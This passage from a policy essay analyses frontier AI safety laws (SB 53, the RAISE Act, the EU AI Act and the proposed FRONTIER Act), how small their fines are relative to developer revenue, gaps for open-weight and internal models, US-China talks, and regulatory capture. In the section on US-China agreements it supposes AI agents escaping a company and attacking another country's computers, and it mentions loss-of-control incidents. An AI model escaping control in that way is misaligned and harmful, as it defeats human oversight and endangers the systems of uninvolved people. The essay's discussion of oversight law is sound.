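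The easiest way to obey such a law is to promise very little. Suppose one company promises monthly tests by outsiders and misses a month, while another promises tests "where appropriate" and never runs any. The first has broken its framework and the second probably hasn't, although the first is much more careful. As legal deadlines approached, companies published longer frameworks with fewer firm commitments to stop. This incentive would produce that change, although competition could also explain it.

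### Fines compared with revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. The largest fine under SB 53 is 0.006% of that quarterly revenue. The table compares the three laws with the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Congress has not passed.

| Law | Largest fine | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
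| RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 8 or 23 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue, or about $1.5 billion on Anthropic's 2026 revenue | 8 days |
| FRONTIER Act, most duties | $1 million per violation per day | 8 minutes for each day |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | $10 million per violation per day | 78 minutes for each day |

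The EU figure assumes Anthropic's revenue is about $50 billion in 2026. The growth rates in the company's securities filing imply about $33 billion for the first three quarters, and the estimate adds fourth-quarter revenue no higher than the third quarter's.

Suppose a safeguard costs a company 1% of its revenue, or $500 million a year. SB 53's fines would exceed that cost only if the company committed more than 500 violations and paid the maximum for each. Under the FRONTIER Act, a violation that lasted all year would cost up to $365 million, so two such violations, both fined at the maximum, would exceed the cost of the safeguard. The EU's maximum fine is three times the safeguard's cost, so a company that cared only about the fine would comply if it thought it had more than a one-in-three chance of paying the full amount.

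The EU's cap on fines is weaker for a company that grows very quickly, because the cap depends on the previous year's revenue. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion. At that rate of growth, 3% of last year's revenue is 0.25% of this year's, so a company would save money by skipping a safeguard that costs 1% of this year's revenue, even if it were certain to receive the maximum fine.

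SB 53's fine may be large enough to make companies publish documents and report incidents, since doing so usually costs them much less than $1 million. But it is far too small to make a company keep an expensive promise in its framework. Other consequences can be more serious. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from the EU, for example, a 30-day ban there would cost it about $1.1 billion in sales. Evidence from a public lawsuit could also alarm customers and help injured people win compensation.

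### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the Democrat Lori Trahan and four other members as co-sponsors and shows that the House sent the bill to two committees the same day. The bill doesn't appear to have become law by early December.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three tiers of developers, all of whom have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

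| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the government |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Follow a framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Give a licensed verification organisation access to unredacted records at any time |

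The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set federal minimum requirements, making it harder for a company to comply by promising almost nothing. The bill would also cover more incidents than SB 53. It counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt.

Verification organisations would assess both whether a company had followed its plan and whether its precautions were enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard could permit a great deal of danger. If people expected a model to bring $2 trillion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a 10% chance of catastrophe would pass, because the expected loss is $1 trillion. The company would collect much of the benefit from a risk that falls mostly on the public.

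A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on preliminary evidence, or up to 90 days after a formal finding. The secretary could renew the 90-day order only by making a new finding. Companies that ignored an order would face the larger daily fine, and wilful violations would be crimes.

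OpenAI called in September for mandatory national rules, including testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Days later, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits, but not the whole bill. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment.

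The bill would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, and its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. One national rule would be cheaper to follow than several state rules. But if Congress later weakened the national rule or the government didn't enforce it, states could not impose their own duties in its place. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups including ARI (2026) urged senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. The coalition wanted the government, rather than AI companies, to set binding standards.

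### The bills that senators blocked

The bill that failed in the Senate on September 29 was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, a mandatory-review bill from the Democratic senator Mark Warner, not the FRONTIER Act. Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if one senator objects, and the Republican Ted Cruz objected (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The result doesn't show whether a majority supported the bill.

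Two weeks earlier, the Republican John Kennedy had used the same procedure for his AI Emergency Button Act, often called the "kill switch" bill, and it had also failed (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Senators were also negotiating a broader draft that would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Those bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

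In November, lawmakers from both parties formed a caucus to work on AI safety legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). Both parties and at least one leading developer have supported some form of mandatory oversight, but Congress does not appear to have passed any as of early December. For now, American developers' legal duties come mostly from the states and the EU.

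### Amodei's five principles

Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation in November 2026:

1. Developers must assess their models' risks.
2. They must test their models and submit to audits.
3. They must admit embedded evaluators.
4. The law must set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement.
5. The law must provide a way to pace the frontier of AI as a whole.

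The FRONTIER Act largely covers the first two. Its verification organisations would have some of the access that embedded evaluators need, but the bill has no general speed limit. The secretary could stop a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

A speed limit would probably change competition more than the other principles would, because it could make every developer wait longer between models, which Amodei recommends but Anthropic hasn't done alone. But it would be hard to enforce, because outsiders can't see how a company uses its unreleased models. Regulators would need evaluators inside the company, or employees willing to report breaches.

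Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also thinks a company that follows the rules should still be liable for harm if it failed to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points and would let federal law override state law on frontier safety only in the narrowest areas. Liability can partly offset the weakness of fixed fines, because compensation grows with the harm, up to what the company can pay.

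### Developers abroad

Laws can reach foreign companies that do business in a country, but regulators have little power over a developer with no staff or assets there. Coverage thresholds may also exclude some foreign developers. Alibaba's revenue is far above SB 53's $500 million threshold, but the law applies to it only if it has also trained a large enough model. An independent Chinese laboratory with revenue below the threshold would be exempt from most of the law's duties, however capable its models were.

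Since 2023, China has required security assessments for many public AI services, largely to control the content they produce. A developer can comply with these rules without using the safeguards its American competitors have to pay for.

Suppose a law covers only three of the five firms. Those three adopt the technique and lose 18 each, which is better than the 20 they would each lose if nobody adopted it. The two firms outside the law lose only 8 each. The law makes all five firms better off, but the three it covers have good reason to complain and to ask for an exemption.

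Amodei argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to restrain China. He supports keeping export controls on advanced chips. In the precipice model, a developer with a larger lead can take more precautions, so slowing Chinese developers might make American ones more careful, but it wouldn't make the Chinese developers adopt any safety techniques.

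### Downloaded models and internal use

A regulator can require tests before a developer releases an open-weight model, but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The EU places lighter duties on some open-source models, but not on those with systemic risk. The FRONTIER Act would treat releasing a model's parameters as a substantial change that requires a risk assessment. Such rules affect the decision to release a model, but do little about models that are already public or the people who modify them.

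SB 53 applies only to developers that have themselves used, or plan to use, more than 10²⁶ calculations in training. The Commission's guidelines treat somebody who modifies a model as a new provider if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute than either threshold, so the person who removes them has no duties as a frontier developer, though they may commit a crime with the model. Because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, this gap in the law could soon matter for abilities that closed models have recently gained.

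Internal use is also hard to regulate. The EU's duties mainly concern models on the European market, and a model used for purely internal work can fall outside them. Companies that follow the Code also assess risks during development, but only for models they intend to sell in the EU. California requires summaries of assessments of internal risks, but usually only every three months. At the rate of progress METR reported in November, the length of the tasks models can complete would nearly double between summaries. The summaries might help officials notice a problem, but because they are confidential, they can't assure competitors that everyone is being careful.

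### Rules that go out of date

A law that requires a specific technique can keep developers using it after a better one exists. If legislators had required Anthropic's original classifiers in early 2025, for example, companies might have had to keep running them after a much cheaper version appeared a year later.

The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid this by setting requirements for frameworks and having officials review those requirements at least once a year. Verification organisations would have to explain how their methods would keep pace with new models, and would lose their licences if technology made the methods obsolete. Even flexible rules would begin with a delay, because the first rules would be due 180 days after the bill became law and companies would have at least a year to publish their frameworks.

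Thresholds based on computing power can go out of date too. Suppose the number of calculations needed to reach a given ability halves every year. A model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today would need only 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. It would be just as capable but would fall below the American threshold, though still above the EU's. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it. That would protect smaller companies as training gets cheaper, but it could leave equally dangerous models uncovered by the law. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the recommendations don't change the law by themselves.

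### What the United States and China have agreed

Only an agreement between governments could place similar duties on American and Chinese developers. In September 2026, during a state visit by President Xi Jinping, the two countries announced a dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. After President Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. In its account of the talks, China said that AI should always remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released afterwards included this.

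If AI agents escaped from a company in one country and attacked computers in the other, a quick explanation over the hotline might stop a government from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. Officials could also use the dialogue to compare tests and learn which dangers worry the other side.

However, the talks have not produced any precaution that developers in either country must take. They have not settled which models an agreement would cover, who would inspect the companies or what would happen to one that cheated. American companies therefore can't treat the talks as evidence that Moonshot or DeepSeek will accept the same alignment tax. Chinese companies have no assurance about OpenAI or Anthropic either, and American export controls give them further reason to doubt that the United States wants an equal arrangement.

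### Regulatory capture

Critics suspect that the leading AI companies want regulation partly to protect themselves from competition. This would be regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models threaten their sales.

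The suspicion is reasonable because many of the costs of regulation are fixed. A law that costs every company $10 million a year to comply with would take about 0.02% of Anthropic's estimated 2026 revenue, but 2% of the revenue of a company that makes $500 million. A rule against releasing powerful open-weight models could help closed developers even more, since it would remove products that customers can run without paying those developers. Large companies can also afford the lawyers and engineers who help officials write the technical details.

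This objection is weaker against laws that exempt smaller companies, as current ones partly do. Most of SB 53's duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and the FRONTIER Act would require its most intrusive oversight only of companies that had spent at least $10 billion on AI. These thresholds put most of the burden on the companies accused of wanting to escape competition. The EU has no revenue threshold for models with systemic risk, so the objection is stronger there.

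The industry was also divided over SB 53, which doesn't fit a simple account of companies seeking strict rules to exclude newcomers. Anthropic supported the bill, but two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, according to a California Assembly analysis. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened the law and dropped safety and liability provisions after technology companies lobbied them. That would be a different kind of regulatory capture, in which companies make rules too weak to restrain anyone.

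Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would be unlikely to request either. Anthropic may still benefit, because it already does much of what he would require and its rivals would have to catch up. But making rivals catch up is also how a law would spread a safeguard beyond the companies that already use it.

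A company's motive for supporting a rule is therefore weak evidence about whether the rule is good. Better evidence is whether the rule restrains its supporters, whether small developers that pose little danger can afford to comply, and whether people without a financial interest in the industry can change it. The FRONTIER Act does fairly well on the first two. Its restriction on state laws is harder to defend, because it would leave Congress and one federal department as the main bodies able to correct a weak rule, and the largest companies could concentrate their lobbying on them.
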